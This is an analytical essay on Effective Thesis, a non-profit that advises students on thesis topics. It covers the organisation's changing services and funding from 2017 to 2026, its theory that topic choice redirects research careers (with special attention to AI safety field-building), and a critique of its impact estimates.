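# Effective Thesis: its theory of change and its place in AI safety field-building

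## What Effective Thesis is and how its services have changed

Effective Thesis is a small non-profit that helps university students choose what to research for their theses and tries to steer them towards problems it considers pressing. *Our Mission*, a page on its website, estimates that a bachelor's or master's student spends 300 to 600 hours on a thesis, and that a doctoral student can spend more than 6,000. The organisation works mostly online, charges students nothing and accepts applicants from all disciplines.

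Effective Thesis grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. People in EA divide the world's problems into broad cause areas, such as animal welfare and biosecurity. Another is AI safety, the technical and governance work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Effective Thesis has always covered several cause areas, but AI safety has drawn students from early on. In June 2020, Effective Thesis reported that of the 79 applicants in 2019 with known interests, 16 were interested in technical AI safety, 15 in animal welfare and 13 in AI governance. When Effective Thesis brings such students into AI safety, it is doing field-building, which means increasing the number, skill or connections of the people in a field rather than doing the field's research.

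Effective Thesis's underlying belief, that choosing a topic is a good moment to redirect a research career, has hardly changed since 2017. The organisation has changed its services for students several times, and it published its reasons for at least the earlier changes.

### A website of topics, 2017–2018

David Janků founded Effective Thesis in the summer of 2017 with the support of the Czech EA Association. (He dated the founding to June in Effective Thesis's May 2019 report, but its website now gives July.) Jan Kulveit, also of the association, had suggested the idea, and a donor, Greg Colbourn, helped fund the project.

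The first design was a website where students could filter thesis topics by discipline and interest, read why each one mattered, and start from the sources listed with it. The team asked EA research organisations to propose topics and to advise students who took one up. Much of the appeal was that universities already supplied everything except a good topic. Most European universities require a thesis, a supervisor advises on it, and a committee grades it, but many students struggle to find a subject. In a May 2018 review of the project, Janků and Kulveit wrote that they wanted it to change students' trajectories, produce extra research in EA cause areas at little cost to EA funders, and familiarise supervisors and examiners with EA ideas.

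After almost a year and about 1,500 hours of work, 12 students were writing on topics from the site. Marketing was one problem. Google had donated up to $10,000 of search advertisements a month, but these had brought in no students who wanted a topic. Posts in EA Facebook groups and word of mouth did better. Janků and Kulveit also concluded that the design was not working well. The best EA research organisations had too little time to propose many topics, so the list mostly reflected who had been willing to help. For example, many topics were about wild animal suffering because the organisation working on it had been more cooperative than the others. Many topics were interesting but probably too hard for a master's or even a doctoral thesis, and students would have had trouble finding an adviser for many others. Most students had also never written a thesis and had no good overview of the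 research landscape, which made it hard for them to choose from a list.

Janků and Kulveit considered asking academics to offer such topics to their own students, since most students ask a teacher anyway. Instead, they launched coaching in 2018.

### Coaching, 2018–2020

In thesis coaching, a student has one or a few conversations about research direction and gets introductions to researchers. Janků matched each applicant with a volunteer coach, usually a researcher from the EA community, for a single call of about an hour. He then interviewed the student about what had changed, and planned to interview them again after they finished the thesis. A grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism funded the trial from August 2018. Janků hoped tailored advice would attract more students than the list had, and lead them to better choices.

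It did attract more: 111 people applied in the first five months, though only about a third completed the whole process. The report that Effective Thesis published in May 2019 is less encouraging about the choices. A third of the coached students had mostly valued general advice on research direction, a third had valued advice on academic careers, and the remaining third had wanted help with a topic they had already come up with. The project's counterfactual impact (the part of an outcome that would not have happened without its help) was limited mainly because coaches did not suggest specific enough topics.

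Janků still thought that specific topics, the organisation's original product, would do the most to raise that impact. But by then he had stopped promoting them on the website and replaced them with profiles of promising research directions for each discipline and a page of research agendas from across the EA community. He could not tell whether the coaching was badly designed, whether coaching was the wrong way to deliver specific topics, or whether the task was just too difficult.

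In a question under the same report, a reader asked whether any researcher, policymaker or charity had used the students' work, which the reader had assumed was the point of the project. Janků replied that he had promoted it that way early on, but that over the past year he had given less priority to the theses' direct impact because he thought it was much more valuable to influence what someone works on for years afterwards, or to build the skills they would need. Many organisations also did not seem ready to take help from students, and theses took anything from three months to two years, usually about seven months. He planned to keep tracking direct use and to revise his view if the data contradicted it.

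I think this change of plan is more important than it looks, because it alters what would count as success. If the aim is to produce useful theses, one can check whether people use them. But if the aim is to develop researchers, a thesis that nobody reads may still have helped with that, and the evidence comes much later. Janků put the delay at up to two or three years.

### An exit grant, then twelve times as much money

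In *July 2019* (2019), a report on grants to projects that support other EA work, the EA Meta Fund's managers announced a small early grant of $10,000 to Effective Thesis. They liked that a researcher would spend one to three hours helping a student, who would then spend roughly 300 hours on the topic. They were also impressed that Janků had recruited 44 coaches, who could take on at least twice as many students as they were helping. They called the grant experimental and expected to gain more from what they learned than from the direct results.

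By June 2020 Janků was looking for about $20,000 for the rest of that year and $40,000 for 2021. In a report Effective Thesis published that month, he said he was unsure whether students mainly needed help with a specific topic to move to more important research.

In September the same fund, by then called the EA Infrastructure Fund, gave Janků a $20,000 exit grant. According to its *Off-Cycle Grants 2020* (2020), the fund's managers stood by their reasons for the first grant and had a positive impression of many aspects of the project, but now thought a network of volunteers might run it better than a single full-time manager. The grant gave Janků six months to shrink Effective Thesis to a volunteer-led initiative or find another funder. The managers did not say whether anything had disappointed them; they usually left reservations out of their public reports.

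In November 2020 Janków's successor became the next problem.

He announced that he was moving to another role, and Effective Thesis advertised for a half-time successor at $1,450 a month before tax. The salary was secure for 11 months, after which the new manager would have to raise the money for it. Three volunteers, each giving 10 to 15 hours a week, would do much of the remaining work. This arrangement was roughly halfway between what the fund had suggested and what had existed before. A second funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, contributed $15,000 around this time, according to the EA Forum's topic page *Effective Thesis*.

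In the end Janků stayed. He was hiring again by May 2021, and Effective Thesis' *Meet our team* credits him with six years as director.

Then the EA Infrastructure Fund changed course. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021), in *May-August 2021*, announced a grant of $239,200, about twelve times the exit grant, to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff for a year. Michael Aird, who evaluated the application, considered the work so far "decent but not amazing". He thought the need was real, the record reasonable for so low a budget and the plans pretty good, and he made any further support depend on progress. Aird did not return to the earlier idea that volunteers might do the job better. It may have helped that the fund was giving away far more money: its managers expected to award over 2.7 times as much in 2021 as in 2020. Its three grants to Effective Thesis add up to $269,200.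 (The EA Forum page has "nearly $250,000", which leaves out the exit grant.)

Effective Thesis used the money to add services around the coaching, on the reasoning that aspiring researchers need more than a topic. Effective Thesis announced most of them in November 2021 and the last two in March 2022:

- A database of academics who might supervise theses in the recommended directions. Students got advice on how to approach a supervisor, but had to make contact themselves.
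- A newsletter of jobs, internships, funding and other openings for people with at most two years of professional experience.
- An award for student theses, which rewarded a well-chosen question and careful work, so that a negative result could win. Janků, in *Exceptional Research Award by Effective Thesis (ETERA)*, counted 35 submissions and ten prizes in autumn 2022.
- An online community. About a fifth of students had told the organisation that meeting people with similar research interests was what had helped them most.
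- A database of funding sources for doctoral students.

The coaching changed too. Coaches now helped students think through the choice, then introduced them to experts in the field.

By the summer of 2022, Effective Thesis had become a legal entity and had six paid staff, who did the work of about four full-time employees. It had spent about $160,000 in a year. In Effective Thesis' *Activities and Impact Evaluation*, published that August, Janků asked for between $300,000 and $1,366,000 for the next year, depending on how fast the organisation grew. One idea he listed was an internship programme that would pair students with experts for three to six months, but the organisation had taken no steps towards it, and he was unsure whether it deserved priority.

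### New directors and fixed programmes, 2023–2026

Most of that growth did not happen. Joël Christoph took over as director in July 2023 and left in August 2024, and Effective Thesis' *About us* page from his tenure lists a team of three. The organisation does not seem to have published the reasons its staff shrank or the outcome of its large funding request.

Its services in this period relied more on resources students could use by themselves. Effective Thesis was rebuilding its site, and the front page, *Shape the Future Through Impactful Research*, offered newsletters, a Slack community, and lists of research questions in AI safety, animal advocacy and biosecurity. It also featured climate change, education and biodiversity conservation, a wider range than the existential risks, animal welfare and global development that Janků had emphasised in 2022. Coaching continued, and there were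 weekly office hours. Writing for Effective Thesis after his term, Christoph said extra donations would go towards translation, more advisers and outreach in low- and middle-income countries.

Around early 2025, Effective Thesis was also inviting students to sign its *Pledge to complete a high-impact thesis*, which it describes as a non-binding statement of intent.

Effective Thesis's larger change in 2025 was a move to programmes with a set length and output. It launched a four-week fellowship for students still deciding between topics and careers, and a three-month fellowship for students ready to work on a particular project. The first appears to have become today's Accelerator, and the second today's Fellowship.

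The Accelerator lasts eight weeks and takes three to eight hours a week, mostly independent work plus one 90-minute group discussion or workshop. Students compare several research directions and finish with a thesis proposal, a career plan and a theory of change, which sets out the steps by which they expect their work to produce the result they want. Staff run some groups online. Campus directors, mostly students or recent graduates, run others of four to six people at their universities or in their regions; one such group was on AI safety in Southeast Asia. Effective Thesis lists nine campus directors, seven of whom founded or help run a local EA or AI safety group. The organisation scheduled its autumn 2026 cohort for mid-October to early December, with applications due by 25 September.

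Effective Thesis' *Fellowship* describes a more selective programme. Applicants choose a specific research question, complete a test task, and speak to the staff and then to the mentor. Those accepted work with that mentor or with a partner organisation for about ten hours a week over two to three months, and can submit the result as their thesis. Most projects are unpaid. The summer 2026 cohort began in July and ran for two months.

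As in 2017, outside organisations and experts supply the questions. But each question now comes with a mentor, staff check the projects beforehand, and students have to show that they suit the project they pick. These changes are sensible answers to the complaints Janků and Kulveit made in 2018, though they also make the programme much harder to scale than a website.

Effective Thesis still offers one-to-one advising alongside the two programmes, and its *Make your thesis matter* also advertises volunteer internships with the organisation. In October 2022 it called this coaching its most important service, but that may no longer be true. It said in 2024 that it had coached more than 500 students and gives the same figure now, so either it has coached few students since or it hasn't updated the count.

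Effective Thesis has also broadened its aim. In 2022 it mainly wanted students who were likely to become researchers anyway, and hoped to change what they would research. It now presents the thesis as a first step towards any kind of high-impact career, and the Fellowship also accepts recent graduates who are not writing a thesis.

Christine PX Tan is the executive director. Effective Thesis' *our mission* lists five colleagues: a head of operations, a lead for the Accelerator, and associates for strategy, outreach and programmes. The head of operations, Annika Martin, received Effective Thesis mentoring during her master's thesis, and three of the other staff or associates also appear among its current fellows. Janků remains on the board. The organisation has depended on funding from the EA Infrastructure Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and some smaller donors.

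## Why the choice of thesis topic might redirect a research career

Effective Thesis wants to influence what people research for decades, and it tries to do this through one decision they make as students. The fullest account of why that should work is in Effective Thesis' *Impact Evaluation* (2021). Together with the organisation's other writing, it amounts to an argument with six premises:

1. Students have to spend hundreds or thousands of hours on a thesis anyway, and many lack a good topic.
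2. The topic they choose shapes what they research afterwards.
3. Good advice about the choice costs little.
4. Students are free to follow that advice.
5. Moving future researchers to more important problems does more good than producing extra researchers.
6. The benefit arrives in time to matter.

If all six hold, a few hours of advice can lead to years of important research.

### Hours that students must spend anyway

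Effective Thesis's estimates of how many hours a thesis takes are not very controversial. Eleven of its students reported spending an average of about 600 hours. The lack of good topics is also easy to believe. In a guest post for the blog The Thesis Whisperer, Janků recalled that most of his classmates had almost no advice and settled for easily accessible topics they had not thought much about. He took a ready-made topic from a teacher, knew nothing about it, and was relieved to stop searching.

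But hours spent on an unimportant topic aren't wasted if the student learns how to do research. Effective Thesis' *Choosing a research direction to suit you* advises bachelor's and master's students who want research careers to put developing their skills and having a great supervisor ahead of working on a pressing problem immediately. It adds that new findings are not the main goal at that stage.

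Forty years of full-time work is about 80,000 hours, so a 600-hour thesis takes up less than 1% of a career and a 6,000-hour PhD takes up 7.5%. Most of the possible gain from the choice of topic therefore comes after the thesis, and depends on whether the student keeps working on that topic.

### Whether early topics last

Effective Thesis's main evidence that they do is a study of physicists. Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, compared the earliest and latest work of 14,715 scientists who had each published at least 16 papers in the American Physical Society's journals between 1976 and 2009. The journals labelled papers with standard codes that divide physics into 67 main topics, such as superconductivity and nuclear structure. From these codes the team calculated how much weight each topic had in a scientist's first eight papers ($g_i$)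 and last eight ($g_f$), and measured the change as:

$$J = 1 - \frac{g_i \cdot g_f}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_f\|}$$

The fraction equals 1 when the two sets of papers cover the same topics in the same proportions, and 0 when they share no topics. So $J$ runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. For example, a physicist who began entirely in superconductivity and ended up working equally on superconductivity and nuclear structure would score about 0.29.

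Most of the physicists changed their research interests little. The share of scientists with a given $J$ fell exponentially as $J$ rose, and complete changes were very rare. Jia and colleagues found much the same pattern when they compared the first and last six or ten papers instead.

This evidence supports Effective Thesis less strongly than it first appears to. A scientist's first eight papers are not a thesis, and a bachelor's thesis usually comes well before them. The sample also excludes anyone who quit physics before publishing 16 papers, so it probably misses many of the people who changed direction most.

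A physicist may stay with superconductivity because she was interested in it before her thesis, rather than because she wrote her thesis on it. If so, persuading her to write the thesis on something else might only delay her return to superconductivity.

Jia and colleagues did find a little evidence against this explanation. Scientists were more likely to publish on subjects they had studied recently than on ones they had studied long ago, and they tended not to return to their original subjects after moving on. When they moved, they usually chose a related subject. The team roughly reproduced the overall pattern with a simple model in which a scientist starts at a random point on a beach, wanders left or right at random and picks up shells. Each shell represents a paper, and neighbouring stretches of beach share most of their topics.

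The simulated scientist in this model has no preferences, so a different starting point leads to a different career, which is what Effective Thesis hopes for. But the model's fit to the data doesn't rule out other explanations. A scientist with constant interests might also drop old subjects because fashions and tools change. Publication records alone can't show which explanation is right. That would take something close to assigning topics at random.

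Other research suggests that changing direction later is expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, to estimate how scientists respond to money for particular topics. Even a small change of direction took a substantial amount of funding. (Myers also estimated that targeted grants may more than pay for this, because they attract more productive scientists.)

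In 2025 Hill and colleagues reported in *Nature* that researchers who move further from their past work have less success publishing and are cited less, a pattern they call the pivot penalty. A likely reason is that their expertise, reputation and contacts belong to the old field. One anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the result.

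If established researchers are so hard to move, it makes sense to reach people earlier, provided that moving is easier then. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at one large US university. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different field from the programme. Among applicants with similar grades and backgrounds, the average switch was associated with a 0.8 percentage point lower chance of admission, against a baseline of 15%. A drop of 0.06 points in undergraduate GPA (on a four-point scale) was associated with about the same difference.

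Switchers who enrolled also took longer to finish. At any given time, their rate of graduating was 10.7% lower than other students', although they published about as much and were cited about as often. Xiang and colleagues don't claim that switching caused the delay, since people who switch may differ in other ways.

These results have mixed implications for Effective Thesis. They suggest that students can change direction fairly easily at the start of a PhD, but also that a bachelor's or master's degree does not strongly commit them to a field. Many of the switches were between related fields, for example from electrical engineering to theoretical computer science, but students who stay in their field can also change topic within it. A student whom Effective Thesis steers towards AI safety at 21 can easily move away from it at 23.

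A PhD topic's influence should last longer because the student builds specialised skills, publications, a reputation and a network around it, which make it harder to change direction later. The Catholic University of America's music school, for example, warns its doctoral students that almost every musicologist is identified with one primary field, typically that of the dissertation. In Effective Thesis's experience, changing direction is harder in economics, psychology and engineering than in the life sciences or philosophy.

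Effective Thesis' *Our advice for an impactful research career* warns that a thesis "could affect what you work on for the rest of your career", but the organisation's *Navigating Your Undergrad or Masters Topic Choice* cautions bachelor's and master's students that specialising early might be a mistake.

A bachelor's or master's thesis can still matter by leading to the right PhD. Xiang and colleagues found that a recommendation letter from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, although the effect was statistically significant on only two of their three measures. Students can get such a letter by writing a master's thesis with a supervisor in that field. In Effective Thesis's June 2020 report, Janků called the PhD a "lock-in point" and considered concentrating on it. He also noted that some students choose their PhD topic in the last year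 of a bachelor's or master's degree, so it might make sense to keep advising them with that choice in mind.

### What the advice costs

In justifying its first grant, the EA Meta Fund compared one to three hours of a researcher's time with about 300 hours of a student's. On those figures, each hour of advice influences 100 to 300 hours of research. Universities and governments pay for nearly everything else, including supervision and, for many PhD students, a salary. This outside funding matters in a field such as AI safety, where specialist organisations have few places for trainees. Advising students also looks cheap compared with the grants Myers found were needed to move established scientists.

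The comparison is too generous, though, because it counts every student who gets advice as one who changes course. The fund's managers expected a small number of cases to account for most of the impact. If one coached student in ten changes topic because of the advice, each redirected thesis takes 10 to 30 hours of a researcher's time. That still seems worthwhile if the new topic is much more valuable than the old one.

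The calculation about researchers' hours also leaves out staff time, which is a more serious omission. Staff have to find the coaches, sort the applications and follow up with students. In 2019, 173 people applied for coaching, and only about 67 used the advice and completed a final interview. The EA Infrastructure Fund still stood by the calculation when it made its exit grant in 2020. That position is consistent, because the advice can take researchers little time even if the organisation takes a lot of staff time to run.

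Janků tried to save senior researchers' scarce time by relying on PhD students and recent graduates as mentors. He also hoped that some of the students they helped would later become mentors.

### How free students are to follow it

Advice on a thesis topic is no use to a student who can't act on it. Janků admitted in 2020 that he did not know how strongly universities push students towards mainstream topics or towards whatever their supervisors know. He assumed that this pressure was weaker than the pressure on start-ups to make a profit, but it could still be strong.

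In the project's first year, some students could not find anyone in their faculty to supervise a topic they liked. Another student, who was doing a master's in mathematics, already wanted to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Nobody suitable at his university could supervise him, so his Effective Thesis coach did. This was a good outcome, but supervising a thesis takes far more than three hours.

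Funding also narrows the choice of topic. Sustainability Methods' *How to PhD* notes that a PhD position on a funded project comes with a clear expectation about what the student will work on, and often with duties to a larger team.

Effective Thesis tells PhD students who hope to stay in academia that it may be best to find the most impressive supervisor they can, even outside their preferred area, and to pick the topic most likely to get into a top journal. In economics and philosophy, it says, those journals mainly publish highly theoretical work. It considers it much more important that the topic also be valuable for the world only where lock-in is strong. This is sensible advice for someone who needs a job, but a student who follows it may well spend several years working on something else.

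The PhD topic is the one most likely to last, but also the one supervisors, funders and journals influence most. A bachelor's student has less to lose by choosing an unusual topic but will probably choose again soon. Reaching students just before they apply for a PhD avoids this trade-off, because they can still decide which supervisors and projects to apply for, and therefore which constraints they will work under. Xiang and colleagues' results suggest that even changing fields at that point only modestly reduces the chance of admission. Effective Thesis's argument is strongest for these students, and much weaker for a second-year PhD student or a bachelor's student with no plans for further study.

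### Redirecting researchers instead of adding them

Effective Thesis expected that most of the future researchers it redirected would work in universities. Universities have far more jobs than EA research organisations, so the approach could in principle grow very large. A redirected student still counts as a new researcher for AI safety, but the field the student would otherwise have joined loses one.

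This is a good trade only if problems differ a lot in importance. On its older website, Effective Thesis suggested that choosing the most impactful area might give someone ten to a hundred times as much impact, based on work by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. In *AI safety technical research*, 80,000 Hours considers technical AI safety possibly among the highest-impact careers it has identified.

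However, people also differ in what they are good at. Effective Thesis tells students that they could easily increase their expected impact more than tenfold by entering a field where they would be near the top 10% of researchers instead of one where they would be average. By that estimate, a student who would be outstanding in materials science but average in AI safety could lose as much impact from the weaker fit as they would gain from the more important problem. The estimate is rough, but it makes a general list of important problems a poor guide for any particular student.

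Janků pictured research topics as a landscape in which the height of each peak stands for how much good a topic could do. This picture fits when there are very many possible topics, some are far better than others, and the best ones are hard to spot from above. Finding them takes what Janků called "local knowledge", which people gain by working in a discipline for years. He thought that students in the middle or later years of a PhD could often spot good topics and explain them to younger students, and that the younger students had not yet specialised too much to switch topics.

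Relying on the knowledge of people in the field seems right for choosing a question within AI safety. A PhD student there can tell a newcomer which questions are too hard, which somebody else has already answered and which suit a mathematician or a lawyer. But that knowledge is much less useful for comparing very different fields. Someone who has spent three years on AI safety has no special insight into whether a particular student would do more good in pandemic research. To make that comparison, Effective Thesis has to judge how large and neglected each problem is and how easily research could make progress on it.

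Redirection can also achieve less than it appears to. If a student wins one of a few PhD places in an AI safety group, another applicant doesn't get it, so the gain is only the difference between what the two would have contributed. Advice adds more when it leads a student in an ordinary department to research something more important than they otherwise would have.

Not all aspiring researchers become researchers, either. Effective Thesis checked on applicants at least 12 months after their graduation or submission deadline. Of those who had said they wanted to become researchers, 33% were on track to do so, 40% were not, and the rest were unclear. Only 6% of those who had said no were on track, so asking applicants about their plans helps to identify likely researchers. But not every redirected thesis should be credited with a whole research career.

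### Whether the benefit arrives in time

A student who chooses a bachelor's topic in late 2026 might finish that degree in 2027, a master's in 2029 and a PhD between 2032 and 2034. Someone who starts a PhD in 2027 might finish between 2030 and 2032. This delay is tolerable for animal welfare or global health, but some forecasters expect AI that can do most intellectual work before 2030. If they are right, many of the careers that Effective Thesis redirects towards AI safety will begin after the most important decisions about AI have been made.

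This complicates Effective Thesis' current case for such a thesis. Its *Theory of Change for High Impact Research* gives the example of a student who compares safety protocols for deploying AI models and hopes that a company will adopt the recommendations. Even if the company ignores them, the student gains skills, contacts and credibility, and can then contribute at a leading lab "over the long term". If the forecasts are right, there may be little time for that. The same problem applies to Effective Thesis' advice that students can build their skills elsewhere and return to more valuable directions later.

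The case against starting a PhD in AI safety now is that the student may spend the first year or two on courses and basic training, has to fit in with a supervisor's plans, and could perhaps do useful work sooner in a job or a short research programme.

However, comparing the forecasts only with the date of graduation is misleading, because PhD students do research before they finish, and in a young field an early paper can be useful. They can also leave if a better opportunity comes up. The forecasts may also be wrong, and someone who prepared only for the shortest ones would regret it if advanced AI took another 15 years. The choice depends largely on the alternative. A student with an offer to do good safety research has less reason to start a PhD than one who would otherwise do a PhD on something unrelated. The objection is weaker for the second student, who is the kind Effective Thesis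 has in mind.

Uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive also reduces the expected value of redirecting a student, by about half if there is a 50% chance that it arrives before the student can contribute. That reduction matters little if the new topic really is ten times as valuable as the old one, but it matters more to a donor who could instead fund AI safety work that produces results next year.

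The automation of research makes this harder to judge. As AI systems take over more coding, experiments and writing, training in particular techniques may lose its value sooner than a sense of which questions are worth asking. That would favour an organisation that teaches people to choose questions. But students may then need far fewer than 300 hours to write a thesis, and they can already ask a chatbot for topics.

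If forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon are right, there is more reason in AI safety to advise students who are close to doing research than those who are several years away, and to favour theses that somebody can use soon. The choice of topic would have fewer years of later research to influence, so the direct use of the thesis would matter more. This weakens Janků's reason for giving that use less priority.

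## What its evaluations show about influence and cost

Effective Thesis has measured its influence mainly by asking students what they changed and how likely they would have been to make the same changes without its help. Its published evaluations, from 2018 to 2022, make it fairly clear that it helped some students a great deal, but they are much less informative about how many. The most impressive figure, a cost of about $2,250 for each student with a lasting effect, is based on nine people and two doubtful multiplications.

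### Early counts and interviews

In 2018 Janku and Kulveit divided the project's £5,400 budget by the 12 students writing on its topics, which gave about £450 per "trajectory change". This treats every student who took a topic as someone whose path had changed. It also leaves out most of the labour, since the team worked 1,500 hours, or 125 per student, and the whole budget would cover only £3.60 an hour. In return, the team expected each student to spend 200 to 300 hours on the thesis.

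The two students who had already finished had both written about AI safety and were looking for jobs in the field. They had also consulted 80,000 Hours and other EA organisations, so Janků and Kulveit could not tell how much the thesis had influenced the students' plans.

The students Janků interviewed from the first five months of coaching rated its usefulness at about 7.3 out of 10 on average and credited it with about 50% of the influence on their decisions about studies, research or careers.

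These ratings are hard to interpret, as Janků's own notes on the Effective Thesis interview questions show. One student told him he would always rate his topic's impact at 9 out of 10, because he would switch to any better topic he learned of and give that one a 9. Another said that any thesis deserved a 1 compared with everything else happening in the world.

The question about what would have happened without Effective Thesis is even harder to answer, because students have to guess. Janků suspected that some students credited the organisation with advice because they heard it there first, though a professor or careers office would have given them equally good advice. In his own estimates, he usually gave the organisation less credit when a student had mainly valued career advice or help with an existing idea.

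A control group avoids this guesswork. J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials, describes a trial of coaching for college students by the company InsideTrack. At three four-year colleges, 35.2% of coached students completed their degrees, compared with 31.2% of the control group. So roughly nine in ten of the coached graduates would have graduated anyway, but none of them could know whether they had needed the coaching. Effective Thesis has never published such a comparison.

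### The 2021 survey

For its July 2021 evaluation, Effective Thesis sent about 104 feedback forms to people whose thesis deadlines had passed, and 44 replied. About a third of them said its main value was its influence on their choice of topic. More than half of that third put their chance of changing direction without Effective Thesis at 40% or lower. So about eight respondents thought the organisation had probably changed what they researched.

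There was less evidence about later careers. Of about 100 people who got a second form a year after graduating, 15 replied. Twelve answered the question about what had changed their career plans, and four of them gave Effective Thesis more than half the credit.

The organisation also lists the people whose expected impact it believes it raised most, whom it now calls high-impact cases. By July 2021 there were 36. Ten were in global priorities research, the study of how to do the most good with limited resources. Five were in AI governance or policy, and one was in a category that combined AI safety and governance. This is a small result for AI safety after four years' work, considering how many applicants were interested in it.

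Janků took some encouragement from the fact that 30% of the high-impact cases were still on track for research careers 12 months after graduating or submitting, compared with 18% of all applicants. But the outcome was unclear for 55% of all applicants and only 20% of the high-impact cases. Among people with a clear outcome, about 38% of the high-impact cases and 40% of all applicants were on track, so the advantage disappears. (It may be real if the people with unclear outcomes had mostly left research.)

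Janků assumed that the people who replied were mostly the more engaged and satisfied ones, and guessed that there was little impact among those who didn't reply. A year later, Effective Thesis assumed nearly the opposite.

### How nine cases became 135

In June and July 2022, Effective Thesis surveyed 549 people who had used its services, and 97 replied, or about 18%. Staff also looked through lists of prize-winners and fellows for people they had helped, and asked them how much difference the help had made. They then chose new high-impact cases according to how much Effective Thesis had influenced each person and how promising that person's work looked. They found 15. (The evaluation's summary says 16, and also gives 134 instead of 135 for the estimate below.)

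Nine of these were short-term cases, which means they showed an immediate effect such as a new topic or a useful introduction, among people who had applied in the previous 12 months. Effective Thesis used them to estimate its total for the year:

1. About one in five engaged users had answered the survey, so it multiplied the nine cases by 5.
2. Only a third of the people it had helped had a thesis due by June 2022. It assumed that the others had not had a chance to report anything, and multiplied by 3.
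3. Of 36 earlier short-term cases, 19 had become long-term cases, whose paths still seemed to show its influence 12 months or more after it had helped them. It assumed that the new cases would last at the same rate.

$$9 \times 5 \times 3 = 135 \qquad\qquad 135 \times \frac{19}{36} \approx 71$$

Dividing the year's spending of about $160,000 by these totals gives about $1,200 for each short-term case and $2,250 for each long-term case.

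Multiplying by 5 assumes that people who ignored the survey were as likely to be high-impact cases as people who answered it. Effective Thesis tried to allow for this by using the response rate among engaged users (21.6%), and conceded that the result was perhaps "still a bit inflated". The inflation is probably larger than that, because all nine cases came from the survey. If four times as many were among the people who hadn't replied, the search through prize lists and personal contacts might have found at least one, although recent applicants had had little time to win prizes.

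The total of 135 cases is also implausibly high, even if some cases came from other services. The label was meant for the few people Effective Thesis helped most, but 135 is equivalent to 46% of the 294 people who applied for coaching that year. Effective Thesis had introduced only 24% of its coached students to an expert, which would be about 70 people if that share held for the year's applicants.

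Multiplying by 3 may be a mistake altogether. Effective Thesis justified it by saying that students received the form only when their theses were due. But it also reported sending the 2022 survey to everyone who had used its services in the past year, and 40 of the 72 coaching applicants who replied had not yet submitted a thesis. Some of those 40 may have benefited later, so a smaller correction could be fair.

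The rate at which short-term cases became long-term ones is a smaller problem. The 36 earlier cases include five that Effective Thesis discovered only because their effects had lasted, so they could not have counted as failures. Without them, 15 of 31 cases lasted, or 48% instead of 53%. (Fifteen and five also make 20, not 19, so one of the published numbers must be off by one.)

The estimate is far more sensitive to the two multiplications:

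| Assumption | Short-term cases | Cost of each | Long-term cases | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Thesis's own estimate | 135 | $1,200 | 71 | $2,250 |
| No cases among people who did not reply | 27 | $5,900 | 14 | $11,200 |
| No correction for unfinished theses | 45 | $3,600 | 24 | $6,700 |
| Neither correction | 9 | $17,800 | 5 | $33,700 |

A long-term case therefore probably cost between $7,000 and $34,000, or 3 to 15 times the published figure of $2,250. Effective Thesis called its figures an upper bound because it couldn't trace people who used the website without getting in touch. It knew of a few, including a reader who found out about a charity there and later co-founded another organisation. But even with such people included, $2,250 would be an upper bound only if the estimate of 71 cases were sound.

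Even $34,000 per long-term case could be good value. Effective Thesis suggested that each case might add a couple of years of research on a pressing problem, and two years of a researcher's salary would usually cost more than that. However, a case counts as long-term as long as some influence remains after a year. One student the organisation featured had joined a Stanford biosecurity lab partly because he had read about it on the Effective Thesis website, but he later accepted a PhD place in moral psychology. He also said the effect of his getting the Stanford position was hard to judge, since he didn't know which candidate he had beaten.

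The calculation also counts each person in full, even if there was a fair chance they would have done the same thing anyway. It values the new research at a researcher's full salary, as if whatever the person would otherwise have studied were worth nothing. Effective Thesis expected to need $316,200 to keep its services on their current path for another year, about twice what it had just spent.

### A few people and most of the impact

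After the first coaching interviews, Janků estimated how good each student's change of plan was and how much of it Effective Thesis had caused. The plotted results looked roughly log-normal, with many small values and a few very large ones. He concluded that a few students accounted for most of the impact. The EA Meta Fund's managers shared this view but reported no measurements of their own.

The claim is plausible, because some researchers achieve far more than others. But the scores were Janků's own judgements, and multiplying two scores tends to exaggerate the differences at the top.

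If he is right, averages are of little use. Suppose nine students out of ten gain 1 unit of impact each and the tenth gains 91. The average is 10, though no student gained close to that, and it falls to 1 if the tenth student doesn't answer the survey. Cost per case has a similar weakness, since it counts a future leader of a field the same as someone who found a useful internship. It makes more sense to look closely at the strongest cases, as Effective Thesis has done, and to ask what would have happened to each person without its help.

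In two of Effective Thesis's clearest AI cases, the student was already interested in AI alignment. Effective Thesis gave one of them, the mathematics student whose coach became his supervisor, a way to pursue that interest. It reported in 2020 that he had co-authored a paper on alignment with the coach's guidance and was applying for PhDs in AI safety.

The second student was doing a master's in mathematical logic and computer science and held a scholarship for the top 0.5% of German students. A coach suggested PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, and the student got in. The student rated Effective Thesis 10 out of 10 for help with finding research opportunities, and estimated an 80% chance that they would not have found that help elsewhere. However, someone already interested in alignment might well have heard of the fellowship another way.

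A pure mathematician from the University of Sydney made a much bigger change of direction. She tried AI safety research, spoke to people at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and decided to move into economics to do global priorities research. She thought there was about an 80% chance that she would otherwise have stayed in pure mathematics. She said Effective Thesis "forced me to spend a lot of time thinking", and she also realized from the reading it gave her that global priorities research excited her much more than AI safety.

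Her case is probably better evidence for Effective Thesis's theory than either of the others, but it added nobody to AI safety. Supporting the two alignment students helped the field, because without that support they might have struggled to get started or joined later. That is a smaller effect than bringing in someone who would otherwise have spent a career on something else.

### More help with contacts than with topics

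The 2022 survey found a similar pattern among ordinary users. The 72 coaching applicants who replied said that coaching had helped them most by introducing them to people and giving them career advice. It had helped less with choosing or refining a topic, which surprised the staff.

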